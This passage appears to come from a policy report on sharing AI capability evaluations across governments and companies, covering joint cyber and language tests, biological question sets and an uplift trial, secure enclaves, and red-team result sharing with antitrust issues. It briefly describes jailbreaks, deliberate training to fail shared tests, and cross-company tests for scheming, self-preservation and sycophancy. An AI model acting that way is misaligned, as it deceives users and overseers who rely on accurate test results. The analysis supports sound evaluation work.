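Nine members took part in the second and third exercises: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States also helped analyse the cyber results from the second exercise.

The clearest disagreement between institutes came in the first exercise, on a test of school mathematics. Three institutes gave the same model the same problems. Each institute put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 94.8% for the British institute, 96.4% for the American and an initial 89.9% for the Singaporean.

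The teams shared their code and output logs, went through the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while working towards an answer. After the repair, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which showed that more than six points of the apparent weakness had come from the test set-up.

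The gap was larger on a reading test, although no team had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step, given it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the other two teams had used basic instructions. Which score is right depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone checking what ordinary users will experience might prefer the British figure, but someone worried about attackers should prefer the American one, since attackers will also work on their prompts. The institutes therefore reported the range of scores that different approaches gave.

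For the second exercise, the members agreed on their prompts beforehand, and Britain ran all the main cyber tests. It gave the model ten attempts at each task and limited each attempt to 100 messages. Members in other countries translated tasks and analysed the transcripts. This removed the disagreements, but the members could no longer learn from comparing independent results. When three institutes get the same score independently, each has some reason to trust the others' work. Studying the logs of a test run by another institute shows only that they can interpret a result, not that they can produce one.

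The language tests in the same exercise had more built-in checking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese ones on slightly different computing set-ups. Marking was more of a problem, because human reviewers disagreed with the automated marker in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Cyber puzzles largely avoid that problem, because a flag is either right or wrong in any language.

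In the cyber tests of the third exercise, the three teams started from a common baseline and then each varied different settings. Most settings made little difference, which surprised the testers, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more. In the baseline for the prompt comparison, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, and Model F in about 57% and 8%. Two institutes could therefore test the same model competently and form opposite impressions of it because they used different benchmarks.

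Results may also not be comparable across exercises. The second exercise capped each attempt by messages and the third by tokens. In the third, successful attempts averaged 28 messages and failed ones 133, so a cap of 100 messages would probably have cut short mostly runs that would have failed anyway. On a range such as The Last Ones, where good runs are also long, the same cap would ruin the test.

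Joint tests of closed models have been less closely coordinated. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first shared results, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). This covers more than running the same test twice, but it doesn't show whether either team made the kind of mistake that the mathematics test exposed.

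The institutes repaired the mathematics scores through weekly meetings, shared code and full logs, which is the best evidence that they can teach one another to test properly. Rivals would do better to debug their tests together on old public puzzles, because logs from a successful attack on The Last Ones contain dangerous information, unlike logs from school mathematics.

### Elicitation, real networks and unpatched flaws

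Bucknall and colleagues worry that sharing evaluations will spread elicitation methods that also make models more capable. The joint exercises suggest that some of these methods are much more sensitive than others.

Prompts look like the least sensitive part. Careful prompting raised the American score on the reading test, but in the third exercise two more elaborate prompts asking for explicit reasoning didn't improve results on either set of puzzles. On Intercode they lowered Model E's success rate from about 68% to 62 or 63%, though a fuller statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts overall. This may be because instructions can specify how a model should answer a reading question, or when it should say it has no answer, but can't give it a hacking skill it lacks.

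Both models struggled to stay productive over a long attack. Model F called a tool that let it give up long before it ran out of tokens. Model E kept going, but in 55% of its samples it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, which is why giving it more tokens hardly helped. A way to stop this repetition would improve the test, but it would also make the agent better at hacking.

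However, keeping such methods secret protects only part of the advantage. The models that AISI ran on The Last Ones got further with larger computing budgets, and a rival can spend more on computing without knowing the methods.

An invented network is safer to share than a copy of a real one but somewhat less realistic, and the pressure to use real networks will grow. AISI intends to track how well AI finds flaws and carries out test break-ins on real-world systems, and it could hardly show the results to a foreign partner before the owners had fixed the flaws.

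Undisclosed software flaws are harder to avoid. A puzzle built on an old, repaired flaw is safe to publish, but a model may have read about the flaw in training. An undisclosed flaw makes a much better test, but it can also be used to attack anyone who uses the software, and a recipient in China might have to report it to the authorities there. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix, the puzzle is safe to share but has lost much of its value as a test.

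### Training towards a shared test

Sharing can spoil even a test with no sensitive content. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the American centre, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Overfitted models learn the particular questions instead of the skill. This is a serious objection to sharing evaluations with anyone, including allies.

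Sharing evaluation tasks can make scores misleadingly low or high. Developers usually train towards a benchmark to look good, but a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may bring delays and restrictions. A developer might therefore prefer to train a model to fail the shared tasks while keeping its ability to attack other networks. If the tasks leaked into training data by accident, a harmless model would look dangerous. A government reading a rival's result would have trouble telling which had happened.

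One response is to keep tasks private. Scale and the American centre did this with DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and Fenkell said that keeping the data inaccessible to models was the key to trusting the results. But outsiders then receive only a score. They can't inspect the questions for errors like the wrong file name in Intercode, or learn to run the test.

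Held-back tasks don't stay secret indefinitely. When a tester runs them on a closed model through the developer's own service, the developer's computers receive every question. The tester can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, but that promise is easier to enforce if both are subject to the same courts. An expert might need a few days to replace a leaked puzzle, but replacing a 32-step network is a much larger job.

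Allies have shared a private test without publishing it. For the second joint exercise, France let Britain run a private French cyber benchmark of 13,000 prompts on Mistral Large. Because that model has open weights, testers can run it on their own machines without revealing the questions to the developer. France still had to trust the British institute with the questions, and it would probably be slower to share them with a Chinese one.

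Alternatively, the test's owner can run it on the recipient's model. NIST started a programme like this in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers submit models, NIST runs them on data the developers never see, and each developer learns how its model compares with others. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, not cyber attack, but the method would work for a cyber test range.

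This keeps the test fresh, but the recipient has to expose its model. A Chinese developer would have to give an unreleased system to a country that also inspects Chinese models as possible threats. An American developer would object just as strongly to a test in Beijing. The owner may also bring out less of an unfamiliar model's ability than its developer could, and so report a score that is too low. If the model is open-weight, the owner needs no permission and the model is already exposed. Even then, the recipient gets a result without learning how to produce one, and has to go back to the owner for the next model.

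An owner could also publish half of its tasks and keep a similar half hidden. Outsiders could learn from the published tasks, and a model that did much better on those than on the hidden ones would probably have trained on them. The owner would have to build twice as many tasks and make the halves equally hard, which is difficult when there are only a few large ranges. Someone with access to both halves and the model would also have to run the comparison.

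Sharing retired tests avoids most of these drawbacks. The Last Ones has become less useful to AISI since May because the strongest models often complete it, which makes it hard to tell which of them is the most dangerous. It could still be valuable to an institute that is learning to run long attacks, or one whose country's models get stuck halfway. Open ranges already exist, so releasing it would give little extra help to anyone training an agent to attack. The recipient would get a demanding test and could compare its results with the published scores of named models. It would still have to work out how to get the best performance from an agent over 100 million tokens, and by then AISI would probably be using ranges with defenders.

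## Biological evaluations and hazardous information

Retiring a biological test does not make it safe to share. A cybersecurity test that relies on a software flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed a fix. No similar fix exists for a virus, so an expert's question about why one won't grow, with the correct answer attached, stays useful to an attacker.

Such a question is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, even if it was gathered for safety. General findings can carry some risk too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also warns of attention hazards, where news that a model could help with biological weapons may give someone the idea of trying.

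Biology also has no equivalent of the cyber range, because the work needs a laboratory and people with practical experience. A country that receives results from question sets or uplift studies has to judge how closely these substitutes match real laboratory work.

### Public and restricted question sets

Public multiple-choice sets are the easiest tests to share. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers the theory behind hazardous uses of science, including biological weapons. An institute in any country can download it and score the answers automatically. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on it, against 60% for human experts. That leaves little room to distinguish newer models. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio speaker made the same complaint about many biological tests.

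SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, builds harder tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which it developed with the Center for AI Safety and 57 virologists. The test has 322 questions, many with images, about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Contributors based many of them on problems from their own work and designed them to be hard to answer with a web search. The test covers methods that could be used for good or harm but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

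Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that human experts average only 22.1% on the test, even with internet access and questions in their own sub-fields. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored about 95% of them. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only some of the questions.

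The method behind the VCT is safe to share even where the questions are not. A Chinese institute could apply it without using any foreign questions by recruiting its own virologists, collecting the problems that had held up their experiments, and measuring how well other virologists did on them. This would take a good deal of expert time.

SecureBio's newer tests contain more sensitive material. One covers human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and another, of 96 questions, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes both as non-public. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers, has a research contract with the American testing centre and takes part in another for the EU's AI Office. Competing companies and allied governments can therefore get results from the same supplier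 without sharing questions with each other. A Chinese institute might not trust a US government contractor, and SecureBio might not want to sell to the institute.

Two scores reported for the same test may also come from different versions of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a VCT result from a 279-question version, but the developer left out the 172 questions that need images, so its model answered only 107. Experts scored 21.1% on that subset, close enough to 22.1% that a reader could easily compare Beam's score with GPT-5.5's without noticing that the questions differed. Public tests can also change between uses. When OpenAI tested o3, it changed ProtocolQA, a public test on laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open answers. This made the test harder and more realistic but no longer comparable with the original.

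Refusals are harder to adjust for when comparing scores. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biological content filters switched off, and the model answered almost every question on dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of them. Suppose a model refuses nine questions in ten and gets 70% of the rest right. Its score is 7% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if the tester leaves them out, though the questions it answered may not be representative of the full set. A reader in another country who saw only the 7% could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to answer, when it had refused most of the questions.

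### Experts in conversation with a model

Question sets miss what an expert can draw out of a model by asking follow-up questions. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 to learn what the model would refuse and how much knowledge it had. In two of the experts' fields, the model refused so often that they couldn't determine the full extent of its knowledge.

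The transcripts of such sessions may be more hazardous than a question set. They can show an expert steering a model towards dangerous material, and the expert's notes would reveal which answers were right. The tester can safely publish the number of hours, the experts' fields and their general conclusions. But those conclusions depend on the judgement of three people, and another government could check them only by having its own experts test the same model.

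One of the scientists' methods would transfer well to other institutes. The scientists described a set of samples and a research aim to the model and asked what experiments to do. Its plan largely matched a real study that nobody had yet published. Any institute can run the same test using its own scientists' unpublished work, which the model can't have read and which can be entirely harmless.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

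*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study in a laboratory, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Both groups had received the same four hours of training in using language models.

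Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

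Four of the 77 people who could use models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Growing cells was the task closest to showing a clear benefit from models, with 68.8% succeeding with them and 55.3% without (P = 0.059).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that access to a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

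The main result doesn't prove that models didn't help. The researchers planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group, by the formula they used to plan the trial.

Another country could learn a lot from the trial's design. The research team published its registered plans and analysis code. The tasks used harmless materials and didn't feed into one another, so completing all of them produced nothing dangerous. A board that included biosecurity and national security experts approved publication. Practical lessons from the trial include recording partial progress and running larger pilots, because the researchers and the experts they consulted had badly overestimated how many novices would finish.

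An institute that repeats the trial has to supply its own laboratory, staff and paid participants for eight weeks. It also needs models without filters, which for closed models requires the developer's agreement.

Even an exact copy of the trial might produce a different result in Shanghai. Both groups in Cambridge rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and YouTube is blocked in mainland China. Novices there might do worse without a model and so gain more from having one, unless Chinese video sites provided similar help.

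The result also can't be applied to newer models. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had released several stronger models. These score higher on question sets, but the trial gives good reason not to infer from such scores that a model helps in the laboratory. In the DNA task, models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials, and 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for one to examine. A 2026 model might make fewer mistakes and need less skill to use, or novices might still fail at the same physical steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The result also doesn't cover experts, or the problems of buying materials and setting up a laboratory.

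### Who gets to see what

The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on reporting tiers in March 2025, after discussions among its member companies. It divides the details of a biological evaluation into those anyone may see, those for trusted networks and those that should stay private.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on its own private virology questions and finds no special weakness. Under the forum's scheme, readers would learn roughly the following.

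| Reader | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The test is a set of virology questions; one sample question with the virus's name removed; which model took it; its score beside that of human experts; the overall risk rating; the test's limitations |
| A trusted network, such as a government agency or another developer | All of the above, plus the kind of attacker the developer has in mind, the detailed method, how the developer interpreted the score, and any tools or tuning used to improve the model's performance |
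| The developer, the evaluator and, where necessary, national security officials | All of the above, plus the full question set |

The tiers would change with the test result. If the test showed that a model was easy to exploit, the developer should leave the model's name out of the public report and discuss the weakness privately until it is fixed. If the test found that a model lacked a dangerous ability, some experts would publish more than usual, since there is less to hide and outsiders need the detail to check the claim. A rule like this can reveal the result, because a developer that normally names its models and then stops has probably found a weakness.

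The forum's experts disagreed most about tools and tuning. Many wanted developers to publish both, because a score means little without them. The forum placed both in the middle tier and suggested that developers might publish less specific information, such as the number of hours spent.

Most of what a Chinese institute would need to run the test properly is in the middle tier. The Frontier Model Forum lets whoever holds the information decide whom to trust, and an American company would be unlikely to start with a rival government's testers. Sharing in this tier already works to some extent among American companies. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used their sharing agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier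 AI companies and to circulate tools that are too sensitive to publish.

In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed sorting the pathogen data used to train models into five levels by how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities, with tighter access at each level. Jassi Pannu, one of the group, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance yet identifies the risky data, so some developers guess at what to leave out. She supports access for legitimate researchers but not anonymous downloads. The same reasoning applies to evaluations, because a set of hard questions with expert answers is also good training data.

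Such controls need more than one country to adopt them. As Axios points out, anyone can take a model whose developer excluded the dangerous data and train it on whatever is still on the web. An American restriction would achieve little if a Chinese archive published the same data, and vice versa. An agreed list of risky categories would therefore be worth more than either country's own list, and the two governments could write it in general terms without exchanging any of the data.

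### Thresholds that sound alike

Developers set thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes help with known biological threats from help with novel ones, and its members divide their thresholds in roughly the same way. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers help that would let a novice create a known threat.

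CB-1 and "High" are therefore closely related. If OpenAI announced that a model had reached "High", Anthropic would have good reason to check a similar model of its own against CB-1. It would learn very little about CB-2 from the same announcement, because CB-2 covers more serious weapons and more capable attackers.

A finding that a model falls below a threshold is harder to reuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives an invented example of what a reader needs to know. In the example, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A score below 60%, the level of human novices, counts as strong evidence that a model lacks the ability in question, while a higher score only means that the developer should test further. Another developer could assume better-funded attackers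 or choose a different cut-off and reach the opposite conclusion from the same score.

Two reasonable thresholds can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outscored 95% of virologists on the VCT, so it would have crossed a threshold based on expert knowledge. But o3 was also one of the models available in the Cambridge trial, where people with models completed the core tasks no more often than people without them. On that evidence, it would have fallen short of a threshold based on novices' success in a laboratory. A government that asked a foreign counterpart only whether o3 had crossed the threshold could have received either answer.

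The word "reached" can also mislead. A developer may apply a threshold's safeguards because its tests showed the dangerous ability, or because the tests failed to rule it out. These are different findings for a regulator abroad, but a press release could use the same label for both.

Negotiators would probably make better use of their time exchanging each evaluation's assumed attacker, comparison group, cut-off and score than converting one company's label into another's. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers publish most of these details. A fully specified threat model belongs to the Forum's middle tier, but a description such as "a science undergraduate with $15,000" does not help an attacker.

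### Trusting a score without the questions

Developers routinely publish scores from tests whose questions they keep secret. To accept such a score, a reader has to believe that the questions measure something relevant to weapons work and that the answer key is correct. The reader also has to believe that the model hadn't seen the questions in training, that its refusals didn't lower the score, that the testers brought out its best performance, and that they reported all their runs rather than the most convenient one.

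The STREAM standard would replace some of this trust with evidence. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, how the answer key was checked, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues show that a sample question can still be informative with the dangerous parts removed. Their invented example blanks out the pathogen and the procedure but leaves the form of the task, the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty relative to the others.

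A reporting standard can't ensure that a test is well designed. A developer could fully describe a bad test and meet every criterion, although readers could then see its flaws.

Where a detail is too dangerous to print, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, which would add a statement to the report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already give many details of their evaluations to such outside organisations. This arrangement works well when the reader trusts the institute. If Britain's AISI vouched for an American company's test, a Japanese official would probably be satisfied, but a Chinese official might doubt that a close American ally would report bad news about an American model.

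As with cyber ranges, open-weight models offer a partial check. An American and a Chinese institute could each run their own secret questions on the same ten open models and exchange the rankings. If the rankings agreed, each would have some evidence that the other's questions measured a similar ability, without either revealing its questions. This agreement would not show that either side was being honest about its next closed model.

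### Hiding both the questions and the weights

Testing a closed model normally exposes either the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights. *TRUCE* (2024) describes two ways to avoid this. Both sides can give their secrets to a third party they trust, or they can use secure hardware.

The hardware, called a secure enclave, encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the enclave uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the software they expect.

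*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works as a test. The developer or the evaluator rents an enclave from a cloud company, and both check its fingerprint. The developer then uploads the weights, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each reviews the other's code, which may have secret passages blacked out if those passages can use only functions that cannot send data outside. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed should receive it.

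UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested the idea in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions in place of real secrets, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The run took under two hours. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) reports that the secrecy was incomplete because the evaluators could see the model's structure, though not its weights.

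Trask and colleagues report the first use in which both sides had real secrets. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model, on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. Some of the AILuminate questions concerned chemical and biological hazards, but they test whether a model gives harmful answers, not how much it could help someone make a weapon.

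The evaluators still had to trust several parties. An enclave protects its users only if the chip maker and the cloud company don't work together against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave's signature. Some of its code was also too hard to replace with open software, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. AVERI, the non-profit that ran the AILuminate test, knowingly accepted this.

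Rivals would find that harder to accept. The pilot used Intel and Nvidia chips, so a Chinese evaluator in the same position would be relying on two American manufacturers as well as an American cloud. Moving the test to a data centre in a neutral country would remove the reliance on the American cloud, but not on the chips. The benefit could still be considerable. A state's biological questions may reveal which pathogens it fears and how much it knows about them, and an enclave would let it test a foreign model without disclosing either.

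The use of enclaves is also limited by how answers are marked. An enclave can mark multiple-choice answers itself and release only a score, but a person usually has to read longer answers, as AVERI's staff did in the pilot. If the questions were about dangerous pathogens and the model had no filters, a rival's evaluators would read the model's answers, which could be more hazardous than the questions.

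## Red-teaming results and secrecy between competing companies

A secure enclave works best with a fixed list of questions. It is less useful for red-teaming, because red-teamers read each answer before deciding what to try next. Successful red-teaming produces a set of working attacks, and the developer has to decide whether to share them with competitors.

### Methods, weaknesses and repairs

Red-teaming produces a method, a list of weaknesses and, if the developer acts on the list, a repair.

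The red-teaming method covers who attacks the model, how long they have, what counts as a success and how they record each attempt. A company can describe all this in a few pages without revealing any attacks. A competitor that copied the method would still need people who are good at attacking models.

A list of weaknesses is much quicker to use. Suppose Google's red team finds a kind of request that its model should refuse but answers. If Google tells OpenAI, an engineer there can check in an afternoon whether OpenAI's model answers it too. There is a fair chance that it does, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, using example answers and people's ratings. A case that one company's examples missed may also be missing from another's. But a mistake in Google's own filtering software probably affects nobody else.

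OpenAI could not copy Google's repair directly. If Google trained its model on examples of the attack, it changed weights that OpenAI's model doesn't have. If Google adjusted a filter, it set the filter to suit its own model and customers. OpenAI would have to make its own repair and check that its model hasn't started refusing harmless questions. Google could still save OpenAI some work by saying which kind of repair succeeded, or by sending the training examples.

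A list of weaknesses is therefore more like a warning than a practice. If Google shares its list with OpenAI, the list helps OpenAI fix those weaknesses, but OpenAI will depend on Google for the next list unless its own team can find new ones.

The list is also the most dangerous of the three to publish. Once Google has repaired its own model, the same attacks may still work on everyone else's, so publishing the list early would put OpenAI's customers at risk.

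### The agreement between six companies

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum use an agreement they signed in March 2025 to warn one another privately. The forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what the companies could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and the information must fall into one of three categories. The last column of the table gives an example of how a recipient might use each.

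| Category | What it covers | Possible use by a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways round a model's safeguards, inputs designed to mislead it, tampering with its training data | Check its own model for the same flaw |
| Threats | People trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, their methods, and technical signs of an attack | Look for the same attackers among its own users |
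| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, cyber attack or acting autonomously | Test its own next model for the same ability |

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. One is generating training examples that address a known gap, so a member may use a competitor's warning to fix its own model.

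Such limits are hardest to apply to capabilities of concern. If researchers at Meta learn that a competitor's unreleased model can do something theirs can't, they can't forget it when they plan their research.

The forum had earlier tried the idea with material that companies were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards), the forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

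In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* stated that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. Competing companies are therefore exchanging some of the most sensitive results of red-teaming. By May the forum was crediting the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that members have also used the channel to counter distillation.

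Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because the agreement is not public. The forum's two accounts from 2026 don't give the number of weaknesses shared, the companies that supplied them or the time it took to repair them. They also don't cover what happens to a member that receives warnings but never sends any. A company might share only flaws it had already repaired, leaving other companies exposed in the meantime, and nobody outside would know. Each year, the forum could publish the number of warnings and the typical delay before repair without helping an attacker.

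The agreement doesn't cover xAI or any Chinese developer, though their models may well have some of the same weaknesses. In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum did not name the outside developers it hoped to include in its planned pilot, and in May it was still working to expand the agreement. In September, the news list on its website showed nothing about the pilot since that update.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

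In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes the exercise, which the companies announced on 27 August. Each company ran its own tests on models the other had already released, looking for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine testing and oversight.

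For the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, because a filter that blocked a question would have hidden how the model itself would respond. The results therefore describe the trained models, which ordinary customers would have found harder to misuse with every filter on.

Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, where "aligned" means behaving as their developers intend. It found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's rules ahead of conflicting instructions and at recognising when they were unsure. The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks aimed at their trained refusals. On tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of the model), they did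 especially well on some and especially badly on others.

Each company had its models assessed by people who had not built them. Both companies' models showed some sycophancy, which is direct evidence that competitors can share a weakness. It is less clear how much testing practice the companies exchanged, since OpenAI could receive Anthropic's findings without learning to run Anthropic's tests. The government institutes learned more about testing when they gave one model the same mathematics problems, because they could trace differences in their scores to mistakes in their own set-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic could get a similar benefit by running each other's tests on their own models and comparing the scores.

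The models were also slightly out of date by the time the results appeared, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1. Each company said its newer model was an improvement. Testing before release would have given them more time to act on the results, but each would have had to show a competitor its next product. The two companies nearly agreed to a further exchange in 2026, which would also have been limited to public models.

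### Trade secrets

A test report can reveal how a company built its model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that computing and training information is commercially sensitive and that the company cannot share it publicly.

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for keeping a jailbreak from competitors, because the jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed, which any customer might have discovered. It is a much better reason for withholding an explanation of the failure. For example, finding out whether training taught a model to deceive people requires examining the training data and what the training rewarded, which competitors would most like to see. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that this overlap between what investigators need and what competitors want can lead to arguments and redactions.

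So far the companies have mostly relied on contracts. For example, the members' lawyers approved the forum's categories and permitted uses. The companies didn't need a new statute for this, because American trade secret law already protects a secret that its owner shares in confidence, and a court can award damages after a leak.

A neutral intermediary could reduce what companies have to reveal by collecting attacks from all of them, trying the whole collection on each model and telling each company only its own results. No company would see another's attacks or scores. The collection would be very dangerous, so the intermediary would need strong security. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might take on this role. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.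 Without federal oversight, the body would have no power from Congress to demand any company's results.

### Competition law

Companies can probably share warnings about attacks without violating American antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies meant technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, output or business plans. A jailbreak fits that description well, but a warning about what an unreleased model can do fits it less well because it also reveals information about a future product to competitors.

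Agreements on when to release a model are riskier. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed that none of them would release a model until it had resisted a shared set of attacks for a month. Customers would get new models later, and a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns of this risk in any joint commitment to slow development, and adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection. The three companies could reduce the risk by sharing the attacks and letting each company decide alone what to do if its model failed.

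*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that some companies want a wider exemption and have approached Congress and federal regulators about one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

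Kanter and Lehane are probably right about sharing weaknesses, but a cautious company lawyer will want more than an official's opinion, because private plaintiffs can sue even if the government does not, and a new administration can change its guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In April 2026 the acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, declined to discuss the companies' joint work against distillation but told Semafor that his staff monitor such matters (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

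More than a year after the companies signed their agreement, the forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies still needed clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A company can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, and in the autumn the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

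Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower statutory protection. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September, when the bill was still only a proposal, Bloomberg's source said lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, it would cover most of what the forum's members exchange, but not an agreement about when to release models.

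### Liability and embarrassment

A written warning is evidence that a company knew about a flaw. If the flaw later harms someone, the victim's lawyers can ask why the company didn't fix it. A company might therefore prefer not to receive a competitor's list.

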